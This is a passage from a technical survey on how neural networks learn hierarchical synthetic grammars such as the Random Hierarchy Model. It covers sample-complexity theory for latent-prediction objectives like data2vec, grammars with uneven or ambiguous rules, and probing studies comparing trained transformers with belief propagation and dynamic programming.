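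### Why the target stays equally near

In each round, the algorithm predicts a symbol on the level it has just recovered. Three unknown rules separate the string of s symbols from this target: the rule that produced the string, the rule of the grandparent, and the rule that produced the target. Each rule multiplies the required number of examples by m, so recovering a level with latent targets takes about v m³ examples, however high the level is. If the target were always a visible token, ℓ + 2 such rules would separate it from the string at level ℓ.

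The same number follows from how precise the context vectors must be for clustering. Each permitted string of s symbols occurs at a given position in about P/(vm) of the examples, so its estimated context vector has an error of about √(vm/P). The context vectors of different parents are about 1/m apart, so the error is smaller than this distance when P exceeds vm³. In the example grammar with triples, that is 4,096 examples. Each triple then occurs about 64 times at a given position, and both the error and the distance are about 1/8.

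Korchinski and colleagues turn this into a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm recovers every level below the root, up to the names of the symbols, if P is at least a constant times

vm log(Lvm/δ) + [v m³ / (1 − f)] log(Lvm/δ).

Depth appears only inside the logarithm. The algorithm can use the same examples for every level, and the logarithm covers the risk that an estimate fails somewhere in the tree. The theorem assumes that:

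- some strings never occur, so that f is below 1;
- every permitted string of s symbols has a probability of order 1/(vm);
- the context vectors of different parents are at least a constant times √(1 − f)/m apart;
- the clustering method finds the correct groups whenever each estimate is much closer to its true value than the groups are to one another.

The algorithm must also be given the boundaries of each string of s symbols. Under these conditions, it recovers each level without error, so no mistakes carry over to the next. Random rules should usually satisfy the conditions when the vocabulary is large. But the argument for the distance between context vectors is partly heuristic, because it calculates the vectors' typical size and then assumes that they point in unrelated directions.

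### Stacked networks and data2vec

Korchinski and colleagues simulated the algorithm on grammars with five levels and eight symbols per level, in which symbols expand into triples. The number of examples needed for 50% accuracy grew as a power of m, with a fitted exponent of 3.1 ± 0.3, in agreement with the predicted 3.

They then built a neural network that works similarly, with L − 1 modules, one for each hidden level below the root. Each module has a predictor, which estimates the symbols in neighbouring strings, and a clusterer, which assigns a label to each prediction. The training objective favours the same label for similar predictions and different labels for dissimilar ones, so nobody has to specify the number of groups in advance. The labels become the input of the next module. The prediction targets come from a teacher, a copy of the network whose weights slowly follow those of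 the network in training.

With four levels, triples and ten symbols per level, the fitted exponent was 2.9, with an uncertainty range of about 2.6 to 3.3. Learning from tokens would give an exponent of 5. The fit excludes the smallest value of m, which the researchers consider too small for the theory to apply. Including it lowers the exponent to 2.7. In a separate test, the number of examples needed did not change as depth increased from three to seven levels, which is more direct evidence for the theory's central claim.

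The network also kept the same scaling when no error signal passed between modules, so it can learn by local rules. This is a stronger result about learning from unlabelled data than the one from Delrocq and colleagues in the previous section. Korchinski and colleagues point out that the local rule in that study received a signal indicating whether two inputs belonged to the same class. The study's training data contained every possible string, so the rule could not have learned without that signal.

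In data2vec, a 2022 method for speech, images and text, a student network receives a string with 15% of its tokens hidden, and a teacher network receives the complete string. At each hidden position, the student learns to predict the average activity of the teacher's top layers. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. The method has no separate modules or clustering step.

Korchinski and colleagues trained a data2vec transformer on four-level grammars with 16 symbols per level, each symbol expanding into a pair. They used a probe to test whether the class could be identified from the transformer's representations. The fitted exponent of m was 2.8 (about +0.3/−0.4). The same transformer followed m⁵ when it was trained to predict the hidden tokens themselves, so the difference comes from the target, not the architecture.

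They explain this by dividing training into phases:

1. The untrained teacher's activity still contains a trace of the hidden token, because a transformer adds each layer's output to its input. Predicting this activity therefore includes predicting the token, which lets the student learn the level-1 symbols from about v m³ examples.
2. The teacher's weights catch up with the student's, and its activity now contains the level-1 symbols too. The student can predict these from neighbouring level-1 symbols, which reveals level 2 at the same cost.
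3. The cycle repeats up to level L − 1.

A network that predicts its own representations could succeed trivially by giving every input the same representation. Under this explanation, the target always contains something the student has not yet learned, so a constant answer is not the best one until the last level is complete.

The argument is not a proof. It assumes that gradient descent finds any correlation that rises above the noise, and in practice the teacher changes continuously. However, the researchers checked two of its consequences. Using probes, they found the hidden symbols in the teacher's activity at the predicted training-set sizes. The student's representations also became less sensitive to synonyms on all three hidden levels below the root, and the curves for different grammars coincided when the number of examples was divided by v m³.

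### The three targets compared

For the example grammar with triples, the theory predicts the following numbers of examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Target | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Class label | n_c m^L | 262,144 |
| Missing token | v m^(L+1) | 2,097,152 |
| The network's own latents | v m³ | 4,096 |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. For a 5% chance of failure, the logarithm in the theorem would multiply the last figure by about nine, though the clustering algorithm needed only about v m³ examples in the simulations. The targets also provide slightly different information, since only the class label reveals the root. Adding some 64 labelled examples to learn the root would barely change the comparison.

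Predicting latents instead of tokens reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of m^(L−2), where m is the number of rules per symbol and L is the number of levels. The factor is 512 here. With two levels there is no gain, because the nearest tokens are already as close as any latent target. With three levels and two rules per symbol, the factor is only 2.

### Whether the gain should carry over to real data

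A large gain on real data would require many levels and many synonyms per symbol, and nobody has measured either number for photographs or text. The synonyms would also have to be nearly interchangeable, but English near-synonyms such as "strong" and "powerful" appear in slightly different contexts, and more data makes the difference clearer. A learner would have to decide which differences to ignore, and its mistakes would enter the input to the next level. The learner would also have to find the boundaries of each unit.

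Discarding the choice of synonym also loses information that matters in real text, because a language model has to produce particular words, and people care which ones. Korchinski and colleagues leave open whether a generative model should learn from latents alone or from latents and tokens together. Some gain still seems plausible, though a gain of several hundredfold is much less certain. Their basic point does not depend on exact synonyms, since two abstract features of neighbouring passages may well be more strongly related than one of those features is to a single word.

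Existing comparisons do not settle the matter, partly because latent prediction can help for other reasons. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) compares planning with models that predict future inputs and planning with models that predict future latent representations. The two perform about equally well on short, easy tasks, but predicting representations is more robust when the inputs contain unpredictable noise or the task requires many steps. The Random Hierarchy Model has no such noise, so the benefit predicted by its theory is a separate one, and an improvement on real data could come from either.

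Korchinski and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that attempts to learn a hierarchy by stacking latent-prediction modules, each more abstract than the one below, had brought moderate improvements at best. They suggest that explicit stacking is largely redundant because a single data2vec network already learns all the levels. This explanation is reasonable, but the modest results are weak evidence for it, since stacking would also bring little benefit if the data had few levels or if the modules failed to find them.

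Newer results show that stacking levels can help considerably with planning. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) trained stacks in which each level predicts further into the future than the one below. A simulated four-legged robot navigating a maze from images succeeded 18% of the time with one level, 39% with two, 73% with three and 63% with four. Three levels did badly on a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were short and left less usable training data.

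Much of the improvement came from dividing a long plan into shorter ones. A control model that planned over several time scales but used one representation for all of them beat the single-level model on average in all four environments. Giving each level its own representation nearly doubled the control's success rate in the maze, helped moderately in a task with a cube, and made little difference in the other two environments. Zhang and colleagues found that higher levels discarded detail only where some quantities changed much faster than others, as the robot's leg positions did compared with its location. These levels correspond to time scales and need not form a tree of parts.

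The planning experiments measured success rates and computation but not the number of training examples, so they do not test the predicted saving in data. Korchinski and colleagues propose testing it more directly by training data2vec and a next-token model with the same architecture on training sets of increasing size. If their theory applies to real text, the two models should differ sharply when data is scarce and arrive at the same representations when it is plentiful.

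## Grammars with uneven rules, varying trees and ambiguity

The basic Random Hierarchy Model uses all of a symbol's rules equally often, gives every string the same tree, and makes it certain which hidden symbol produced which tokens. Real text has none of these properties. Researchers have relaxed them one at a time, and most of the theory still holds, though with different learning curves and larger training sets. The basic model is still used. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) studies a transformer trained on 32-token strings with a fixed binary tree and unambiguous rules.

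### Rules with uneven frequencies

With class labels and equally frequent rules, a network's error drops suddenly at about n_c m^L examples. Real learning curves usually fall gradually, as a power of the number of examples. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, show that uneven rule frequencies can produce such a curve. They make the rules uneven on one level of the tree and keep them equally frequent on the others. On the uneven level, a symbol's k-th most common rule has a probability q_k proportional to k^−(1+a), so a larger a makes rare rules rarer.

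The derivation again compares signal with noise. Suppose the uneven rules are on the lowest level, there are v classes, and a string of s tokens comes from its parent's k-th rule.

1. The string has the same correlation with the class as its parent, multiplied by q_k. The typical size of this signal is q_k/√(v³m^(L−1)).
2. The string appears in the data in proportion to q_k, so its measured frequency with a given class has an error of about √(q_k/(v²P)).
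3. The signal equals the noise when P = v m^(L−1)/q_k.

If all rules are equally frequent, q_k is 1/m and the threshold reduces to v m^L. Otherwise, each rule has its own threshold. The table applies the formula to a two-level grammar with a = 1, in which each rule produces a pair of symbols. The grammar has 25 classes, 25 symbols and 25 rules per symbol. The calculation assumes that a network classifies a string correctly only if it knows the rules behind both pairs. This is reasonable because the grammar allows every string, so changing one pair usually changes the class.

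| Rule's rank | Share of uses | Examples needed | Error once the network knows this rule and all commoner ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 1,000 | 61% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 25,000 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 100,000 | 7% |
| 25 | 0.1% | 630,000 | 0% |

With equal frequencies, the network would learn all 25 rules at about 15,600 examples. With uneven frequencies, it needs fewer examples to learn the first rules and many more to learn the last ones.

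The power law follows from the thresholds. With P examples, the network knows the K most common rules, where K grows as P^(1/(1+a)). The remaining rules account for a share of about K^(−a) of all uses, so the error falls as

P^(−a/(1+a)).

For a = 1 this is P^(−1/2), so halving the error takes four times as many examples. The decline begins only when P is well above v m^(L−1), the number of examples needed to learn a grammar with one level fewer. The tree therefore determines how many examples the network needs before its error starts to fall at the rate set by the rule frequencies.

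Convolutional networks followed the predicted curves for several values of a and m. The curves looked similar whether the uneven rules were on the lowest level or the highest. A learner that memorises items with power-law frequencies has the same exponent, a/(1+a), but memorisation cannot explain the result here, because each string becomes exponentially rarer as strings get longer. The network must be reusing rules it has learned from other strings.

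### Why next-token prediction keeps its exponent

Uneven rule frequencies have a different effect on a transformer that predicts the last token of a string. When the frequencies are equal, the transformer's loss falls in steps that together approximate a power law. In a grammar whose rules each replace one symbol with a pair, with v = 32 symbols per level and m = 8 rules per symbol, learning each further level requires m² = 64 times as many examples and divides the excess loss by v/m = 4. Since 4 is the cube root of 64, the excess loss falls roughly as P^(−1/3), where P is the number of training examples.

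With uneven rules on the lowest level, the first step is itself a small power law. No hidden symbol summarises the tokens right next to the missing one, so the transformer has to memorise which strings of s tokens occur, and it learns the common ones first. From the second step on, it can group strings by their parents. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart calculate that on level ℓ, the strings from a k-th rule become recognisable at about

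v m^(2ℓ−3) / [(1 − f) q_k Σ_j q_j²]

examples, where f is still the fraction of possible strings that the grammar allows. The frequencies q change the position of each step and spread it out, because rare rules take longer. They don't change the ratio between one level's threshold and the next, which is still m². The excess loss also still shrinks by the same factor at each level. The overall exponent therefore stays the same, although the loss approaches a different final value.

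The researchers tested this by training transformers on four-level grammars, with rule frequencies ranging from equal to the extreme case where each symbol on the level above the tokens has only one rule. The loss declined at the predicted rate in every case. A network trained on class labels learns all the levels at about the same time, so the slope of the loss curve depends on the rare rules instead of on a series of learning steps.

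This result may depend on having uneven rules on only one level. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart expect the same conclusions if every level has them, but they did not test that case, and for next-token prediction the conclusions are far from obvious. With uneven rules on every level, the sum Σ_j q_j², which measures how much correlation remains after one uneven rule, would replace 1/m for every rule on the path between two tokens. Each further level adds two rules to that path, so the spacing of the steps would probably depend on a, and the exponent might too.

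### Strings without fixed boundaries

*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) removes the basic model's fixed boundaries between units. Each hidden symbol has m₂ rules that produce pairs and m₃ rules that produce triples. Each expansion uses a pair rule with probability p₂ and a triple rule otherwise. Every branch of the tree still has L levels, but a three-level grammar can now produce strings of any length from 8 to 27 tokens.

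This creates two difficulties, which a few rules can illustrate:

- b → xy
- c → xyz
- d → zxy

The string xyzxy could be xyz followed by xy, which gives the hidden string cb, or xy followed by zxy, which gives bd. The learner does not know where units begin and end, so xy may be a complete unit or part of a larger one. The ambiguity is local if only cb is valid at the next level, because the rest of the tree then rules out bd. English readers meet local ambiguity in "the complex houses soldiers", where "the complex houses" at first looks like a noun phrase. The ambiguity is global if one class can produce cb and another can produce bd, since the string then has two valid labels and the learner cannot tell which is right, however much it trains.

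The fraction f of possible pairs and triples that the grammar allows controls how often this happens. For a string of typical length whose tree contains n expansions, the number of possible tree shapes grows roughly as 2^n. A given wrong shape fits the grammar with a probability of about f^n, because each expansion has to match a rule by chance. The expected number of wrong parses therefore grows or shrinks as

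(2f)^n.

As trees get deeper, wrong parses of the whole string become rare if f is below 1/2 and more numerous if it is above 1/2. Even below 1/2, wrong parses of short stretches remain common. The argument is approximate because it ignores wrong parses that reuse parts of the correct tree. The change around 1/2 is gradual, and it disappears when the vocabulary is very large compared with the number of tree shapes, because a string then has far fewer possible labels than there are classes.

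Parley and colleagues find the best possible accuracy with the inside algorithm, which serves the purpose of belief propagation when the tree is unknown. For every stretch of the string and every hidden symbol, it computes the probability that the symbol would produce that stretch, starting with short stretches and combining them into longer ones. The algorithm requires the rules as input, whereas a network has to discover them.

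### Finding units and rules together

Parley and colleagues propose a learning algorithm that starts from strings and class labels alone. Like the earlier clustering methods, it groups strings of tokens that have the same correlations with the class, but it must also decide which strings are units:

1. For every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, measure how its frequency varies with the class, averaging over all positions in the string. Do the same for triples.
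2. Keep the pairs with strong correlations and cluster them into v groups, one per parent. Two neighbouring tokens that are not a unit may belong to a triple or lie on either side of a boundary. Their correlation with the class is then much weaker, provided the vocabulary is large.
3. Correct the triples. If xy is a real pair, the triple xyz correlates with the class even when z belongs to another unit. A given token z follows xy by chance about once in v times, so the algorithm subtracts 1/v of the correlation of xy, and likewise for yz. It then assigns each remaining triple to the group of pairs whose correlations it matches.
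4. Mark every stretch of each string that one of the discovered symbols could have produced, including stretches that match only by chance.
5. Repeat the procedure with neighbouring stretches in place of tokens. At the top level, count only combinations that cover the whole string.

The algorithm doesn't have to resolve local ambiguities as it goes. It carries false candidates upwards along with the true ones, and the false ones do little harm because they barely correlate with the class. Parley and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the rules if the vocabulary is large enough and the correlations are known exactly. They also tested it on two-level grammars with finite samples. Triples that contained a valid pair did not cluster by parent until the researchers applied the correction in step 3, which separated the groups cleanly.

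The number of examples needed to measure the correlations is about

P* ≈ (2/p₂²)^(L−1) v m₃ m₂^(L−1).

The factor m₃ comes from the bottom of the tree, where the learner must recognise all the triples. There are many more triples than pairs, so each one is rarer. Higher up, the strongest signal comes from branches made only of pairs, because fewer alternatives dilute it. Each of these higher levels contributes a factor of m₂. The remaining factor, 2/p₂², arises because only a fraction of branches are all pairs and because the learner averages over positions without knowing whether a symbol was a left or right child.

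If pairs and triples are equally likely, each further level multiplies the required number of examples by 8m₂ and the typical string length by 2.5. The number of examples therefore still grows as a power of the length, with an exponent of about 3.8 when each symbol has four pair rules (m₂ = 4). Learning without known boundaries takes more examples, but it still avoids the curse of dimensionality, in which the number would grow exponentially with length.

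### Tests on convolutional networks and transformers

Parley and colleagues conjecture that deep networks need the same number of examples as their algorithm, up to a constant factor. They first tested convolutional networks whose filters cover four neighbouring positions and move two at a time, so that they include every pair and triple but do not line up with the units. They varied the vocabulary size v under three levels of ambiguity:

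| Ambiguity | Allowed fraction f | Levels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/v | 2 and 3 | Examples needed grow as v², as predicted |
| Local but not global | 1/4 | 3 | Examples needed grow as v⁵, as predicted |
| Global | 0.6 and 0.8 | 2 | Loss levels off at the best possible value |

The second row is the strongest evidence, because v⁵ is a steep and specific prediction and the strings contain many misleading units. The networks in the third row reach the limit set by ambiguity, so they must weigh the possible parses about as well as the inside algorithm does.

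The researchers then compared the convolutional network with two other architectures in the low-ambiguity setting. One was a standard transformer, and the other had separate filters for pairs and triples, laid out like the table that the inside algorithm fills in. All three followed the same v² law. For three-level grammars, the specialised network needed far fewer examples than the transformer, with the convolutional network in between, so building in knowledge of the grammar's form lowered the constant in the law but didn't change the growth rate.

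The evidence for transformers is limited. The transformer experiments used f = 1/v, which gives each symbol only one pair rule, so m₂ is 1 and the factor m₂^(L−1) drops out. They therefore did not test that factor, nor did they test strings with much ambiguity. If a network needs as many examples as the theory predicts, this shows when the necessary correlations become measurable, but not that the network extracts them by the steps the theory describes. Parley and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain how gradient descent would carry out the correction for triples or keep track of which units are neighbours. Their theory also covers only class labels, and they leave next-token prediction to future work.

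### Blank space and small shifts

A photograph of a dog still shows a dog if its ear moves by a few pixels, but in the basic model, moving a token by one position usually changes the class or makes the string ungrammatical. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) adds blanks to the model to allow for such small shifts. The idea comes from line drawings, where a few strokes define the subject and small changes in the distances between them do not matter.

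In the Sparse Random Hierarchy Model, each symbol that a rule produces occupies one of s₀ + 1 slots, chosen at random, and the other s₀ are blank. For example, if s₀ = 1 and a dot marks a blank, the rule a → xy can produce x·y·, x··y, ·xy· or ·x·y. On the next level down, a blank produces only blanks. With three levels, two symbols per rule and s₀ = 2, the input has 216 slots, and only eight contain a token.

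With the blanks, each hidden symbol can produce different synonyms and also place them in different slots. Neither choice affects the class, so all the resulting patterns have the same correlation with the label. A network that groups patterns by this correlation will merge shifted copies in the same step as synonyms. The model therefore predicts that networks become insensitive to small shifts at the same training-set size at which they learn the hidden symbols.

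To test this, Tomasini and Wyart measured sensitivity to shifts the same way as synonymic sensitivity, but moved tokens within their allowed slots instead of exchanging synonyms. Both sensitivities fell at the training-set size where the networks learned to classify. This happened in convolutional networks matched to the tree, fully connected networks, and standard image classifiers such as VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet.

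The blanks also raise the number of examples needed. In a locally connected network, which has separate filters for each position, a given input slot contains a token in only one out of (s₀ + 1)^L examples. The network therefore needs correspondingly more data:

- locally connected: about s^(L/2) (s₀ + 1)^L n_c m^L
- convolutional: about (s₀ + 1)² n_c m^L

Tomasini and Wyart found the factor s^(L/2) empirically. With three levels and s₀ = 2, the blanks multiply the requirement by 27 for the locally connected network and by 9 for the convolutional one. When there are blanks, a filter shared across positions can learn from a token wherever it appears. Sharing filters did not reduce the requirement in this way when networks learned from class labels on data without blanks. Nobody has explained why the convolutional factor is a square. The experiments cover only two and three levels, and the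 two factors are identical at two, so the evidence for a difference that grows with depth comes from the three-level grammars.

Blanks can also make a task easier if the input size is fixed, because an image with more blanks has fewer informative parts. For locally connected networks, the benefit of having fewer parts normally outweighs the difficulty of finding them.

The model reproduces a pattern that Leonardo Petrini and colleagues found in photographs in 2021. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10, those whose output changed less under small smooth deformations, relative to random noise, also made fewer errors. This is only modest evidence for a hierarchy in photographs, because a network that ignores small deformations should tend to do better whenever they leave the label unchanged, whether or not the image contains a tree of parts. The model also makes a more specific prediction, that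 networks less sensitive to exchanging synonymous parts should be more accurate on photographs. Tomasini and Wyart could not test this because they had no way to exchange such parts in a photograph, but they suggest using diffusion models to do it.

### What these versions still leave out

Each version relaxes one simplification and keeps most of the others, so the effect of relaxing several at once is unknown. For example, when an ambiguous grammar also has uneven rule frequencies, a triple from a rare rule may occur less often as a real unit than as a chance sequence of a pair and an unrelated token, which would make the triple harder to identify.

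All the versions also have a fixed number of levels, so they exclude recursion. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) proves that deep transformers can represent next-word prediction for context-free grammars, but it too assumes a fixed depth and no recursion. Learning a recursive rule from examples may be a separate difficulty. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) trained language models on recursive grammars and then extended the input either at the same depth or with deeper nesting. The models handled the rules well at shallow depth but much less reliably when the nesting was deeper. This shows that a model can learn a recursive rule for the depths it has seen without learning to apply it at any depth. In an informal test, the older OpenAI model GPT-5.1 Instant solved long chains of shallow arithmetic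 but had trouble with a single expression nested seven levels deep, though this is weaker evidence and reveals little about current models.

These grammars also lack context dependence. Favero points out that describing all the syntax of natural language requires grammars that are at least mildly context-sensitive. If context influenced the choice of synonym, a clustering algorithm with enough data could split one hidden symbol into several. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart suggest that adding context dependence might help explain why transformers and convolutional networks perform differently, and how language models learn from examples in their prompts.

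The Sparse Random Hierarchy Model also still lacks graded similarity between symbols, since a token can move but not change slightly. In photographs, a network could apply what it learned about one edge to similar edges instead of learning each one separately. The formulas in this section do not account for this, so they may overestimate the number of examples that images require.

Finally, a tree cannot easily represent information that several distant branches share. A character's name can recur throughout a story, and one light source affects the shading of every object in a photograph. In a tree, two branches can share information only through their common ancestor, so that ancestor would need a different symbol for every combination of content. For example, 100 kinds of scene and 1,000 names would require 100,000 symbols. Favero proposes hidden symbols that carry additional information,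 or models that depart gradually from a tree. Either change would add correlations between branches that the present theory treats as independent once their common ancestor is known.

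## What trained networks compute on grammatical data

A network that predicts a grammar's strings well may follow the same steps as a textbook parsing algorithm, or it may reach similar answers another way. Artificial grammars help distinguish these possibilities because exact algorithms exist for them. Researchers have compared both the predictions and the internal activity of trained networks with these algorithms.

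### Belief propagation on a four-token string

When every string has the same tree, the exact algorithm is belief propagation. The three-symbol grammar from the clustering example is small enough to work through by hand:

- A → ab or cc
- B → ac or bb
- C → ba or ca
- a → xx or yz
- b → xy or zx
- c → yy or zz

All three classes are equally likely, and so are the two rules of each symbol. Suppose the task is to predict the second token of the string x?z?, where each ? marks a missing token.

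1. Pass the evidence up from the tokens. The first pair must be xx, which comes from a, or xy, which comes from b, so it supports a and b equally and rules out c. The second pair must be zx, from b, or zz, from c, so it supports b and c equally and rules out a.
2. Combine the evidence at the root. The hidden string can be ab, ac or bb, all equally likely. Class A produces ab, and class B produces ac and bb, so the class is A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3.
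3. Pass information back down. The message to the first hidden symbol uses everything except the first pair, which would otherwise count twice. If the second symbol is b or c, the grammar allows ab, bb, ac and cc. The first symbol is therefore a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/4 and c with probability 1/4.
4. Predict the missing token. The first token is x, so a would make the second token x, b would make it y, and c is impossible. The odds are 1/2 to 1/4, which gives x a probability of 2/3 and y a probability of 1/3.

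The first pair alone would leave x and y equally likely, so the other half of the string has changed the prediction. If the class were known, that information would enter at the root and travel down the same way. The missing token would then certainly be x if the class were A, and x or y with equal probability if it were B.

Belief propagation is fast because each message contains only one number per possible symbol, however many tokens it summarises. A binary tree with 16 tokens has 15 positions above them. With four possible symbols, there are about a billion ways to fill those positions, but belief propagation needs only one pass up the tree and one down. Sclocchi and colleagues point out that it can also sample complete strings according to their probability given the evidence.

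### A tree with adjustable correlations

In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) built a tree model in which they can remove the correlations above a chosen level. Its strings have 16 tokens, and every level uses the same four symbols and the same rules. Each symbol produces four of the 16 possible pairs, and no two symbols share a pair. Every string is therefore grammatical, as in the Random Hierarchy Model with f = 1. But the rules have unequal random probabilities, so some pairs are more common than others, and a network can learn from unlabelled strings.

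The filter cuts the tree at a chosen level. The program draws the symbols at the cut independently of one another, given the class, and then expands each by the usual rules. Tokens below the same cut symbol keep their correlations, while tokens below different ones are related only through the class. Depending on the level, the string consists of blocks of eight, four, two or one tokens. Each token on its own has the same relation to the class in every setting, so the settings differ only in how tokens depend on one another. Each setting has its own exact version of belief propagation.

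The researchers trained four-layer transformers to predict either the class or a single hidden token. With enough examples, the networks approached the best possible accuracy at every setting. The researchers then tested the classifiers on strings from a different setting. For example, a network trained on blocks of four makes wrong assumptions about strings from the full tree, and its accuracy on them matched that of belief propagation with the same wrong assumptions. The match also held for networks trained on the full tree and tested on filtered strings. This is better evidence than high accuracy alone, because networks that used an unrelated shortcut would probably lose a different amount of accuracy.

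The networks' probabilities were also close to the exact ones, although each training example shows only one correct answer. Garnier-Brun and colleagues treat this as strong evidence that the networks perform exact inference. However, any sufficiently good learner should get this result on strings like those in training, because the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones, whatever method produces them.

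The test on uniformly random strings is more informative, since most such strings are very unlikely under the grammar. The network's probabilities for a hidden token still correlated strongly with the exact ones, but with more scatter. The network had trained on 262,144 of about 4.3 billion possible strings, so it could not have memorised the answers. It had learned a good approximation to the exact function.

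### Longer correlations, one level at a time

The filtered versions of belief propagation also show what a network has learned at each stage of training. Early on, the classifiers' predictions were closest to those of the version that treats tokens as independent given the class. They then moved towards the predictions of versions with larger and larger blocks, and finally matched those of the version that uses the full tree. Networks that predicted hidden tokens went through the same sequence in clearer steps, but needed about 1,000 passes through the data instead of about 10.

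Accuracy on filtered test strings first rose and then fell, because the network began to rely on long-range correlations that those strings lack. Earlier experiments found that networks trained on class labels become insensitive to synonyms at every level at about the same training-set size. The two results are compatible, because this one concerns the order of learning within a single training run.

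In each layer, a transformer updates every token's representation with a weighted average of information from other tokens, and the weights form the attention map. In networks that predicted hidden tokens, the maps matched the filter. They were nearly uniform when the tokens were independent given the class and concentrated on the neighbouring token when the blocks had two tokens. On the full tree, successive layers combined larger and larger blocks, as the upward pass of belief propagation does. The classifiers' maps were harder to interpret, probably because their final step reads all 16 positions at once, so no single position has to summarise the string.

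Probes gave similar results. Each probe was a small network that took a token's representation in one layer as input. It could usually identify the hidden symbols above that token up to the tree level matching that layer, but it did worse on higher ones. Probes trained only at the first and last positions showed the same pattern at other positions, with somewhat lower accuracy. When the training data was filtered, the probes could recover hidden symbols only below the cut, so their accuracy reflects what the network learned from the data, not just what a probe can compute on its own.

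Ordinary belief propagation takes four steps up this tree and four steps down, but the network has only four layers. Garnier-Brun and colleagues show that a transformer can avoid the downward pass by carrying up the tree a table that gives the probabilities of the missing token for each possible symbol at the current level. In the four-token example, the table at the root would give x a probability of 1 for class A, and x and y a probability of 1/2 each for class B. Weighting these by the class probabilities gives x a probability of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before.

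In this design, attention fetches the message from the neighbouring branch, and the rest of the layer combines it with the token's own message. The design uses 28 numbers per token, and the trained networks had 128. Garnier-Brun and colleagues present it as proof that four layers are enough, not as a description of what their networks do. Classifiers with three layers did about as well as those with four, and only single-layer networks needed far more examples. A network can therefore perform well without a separate layer for each level of the tree.

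### Ambiguous grammars with hundreds of tokens

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used much longer strings, with trees that vary in shape. Their main grammars expand the root through six levels, and each rule replaces a symbol with two or three others, so strings can reach 729 tokens, though most have a few hundred. The hard grammars have only three symbols at each level below the root, which makes local ambiguity common. The hardest grammar can probably produce more than 10⁸⁰ strings.

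Networks of GPT-2's smallest size, with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, learned to predict the next token, each from 4.9 billion tokens of fresh data. Each network then generated whole strings or completed strings from their first 50 tokens, and a parser checked whether the results were grammatical. The better networks produced grammatical strings most of the time, whereas random completions would almost never be grammatical. For the hardest grammar, the entropy of a good network's output was about 270 bits per string, close to the grammar's own 268, so the better networks were not repeating a small set of memorised strings.

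Performance depended on how the network represented position. The original GPT-2 design gives each position its own code, while many newer designs use the distance between tokens. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution is zero for a perfect match. On the hardest grammar, it was 0.0046 for the original design and 0.0004 for one that used distance.

In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each of a grammar's three tokens with a list of words. When the lists shared no words, both designs generated grammatical strings at least 98% of the time. When the lists overlapped and the vocabulary had 90 words, the original design's accuracy fell to 70–75%, while the relative design's stayed at 92–98%. Neither design lost accuracy when the lists overlapped and the vocabulary had 300 words, so overlap alone does not explain the drop.

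### Hidden symbols in the networks' activity

Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether the networks represent the grammar's hidden symbols by training linear probes to identify the symbol above each token at every level. The table gives the probes' accuracy for the hardest grammar. It includes DeBERTa, an encoder that reads the whole string and fills in masked tokens instead of predicting the next token.

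| Hidden level | Original GPT-2 design | Relative distance | DeBERTa | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, just above the tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| 2 | 98% | 98% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 95% | 96% | 45% |
| 4 | 88% | 93% | 84% | 59% |
| 5, just below the root | 86% | 94% | 78% | 69% |

Symbols near the root are easier to guess from the token's position, so the comparison with the untrained network matters. The trained networks that predict the next token score well above this baseline on every level, even though they were trained without the trees. They learned the lower levels first. After 2,500 training steps, the original design's accuracy was 99.5% on level 1 but only 69% on level 5, no better than the untrained network's.

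DeBERTa did at least as well as the other networks on the lower levels but fell behind near the root. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that nearby tokens, perhaps 20 of them, are usually enough to predict a masked token, so an encoder rarely needs to identify the larger units to do its training task. Garnier-Brun and colleagues' encoders did represent higher levels, but their strings had only 16 tokens and always the same boundaries. DeBERTa therefore probably fell behind because distant tokens helped little with its training task, not because encoders in general cannot represent deep trees. DeBERTa differs from the other networks in both its training task and its access to later tokens, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

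### Attention that resembles dynamic programming

The standard way to parse such strings is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing and combining the answers to smaller ones. The inside algorithm from the previous section is an example. A simpler version records whether each hidden symbol can produce each stretch of the string.

A parser builds the tree of "the dog chased the cat" from the smallest units up. A network that reads from left to right can complete the object, the verb phrase and the sentence only at "cat", where all three end. It has to retrieve what it stored at "chased" and at "dog", the ends of the neighbouring units. If a network parses this way, two things should be true:

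- The hidden state at the end of a unit should contain that unit's symbol.
- Attention should run from the end of one unit to the end of the unit before it.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that a probe could identify a unit's symbol from the hidden state at the unit's last position or an adjacent one. Attention depended mainly on the distance between tokens, but after they subtracted the average for each distance, the remaining attention favoured the ends of neighbouring units. Different layers showed this pattern for different levels of the tree. They conclude that these networks largely mimic dynamic programming, although the algorithm can be implemented in so many ways that identifying a particular one would be nearly impossible.

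Results from one of their control networks weaken this conclusion. This network's attention weights are fixed, so each head averages over a set number of preceding tokens, from one to 255. The network therefore cannot attend selectively to the ends of units, whose positions vary between strings. On the hardest grammar, its divergence from the true distribution was still only 0.0011, compared with 0.0046 for the original GPT-2 design and 0.0004 for the relative design. Probes also recovered hidden symbols equally well from this network and the relative design, with about 94% accuracy at the level below the root.

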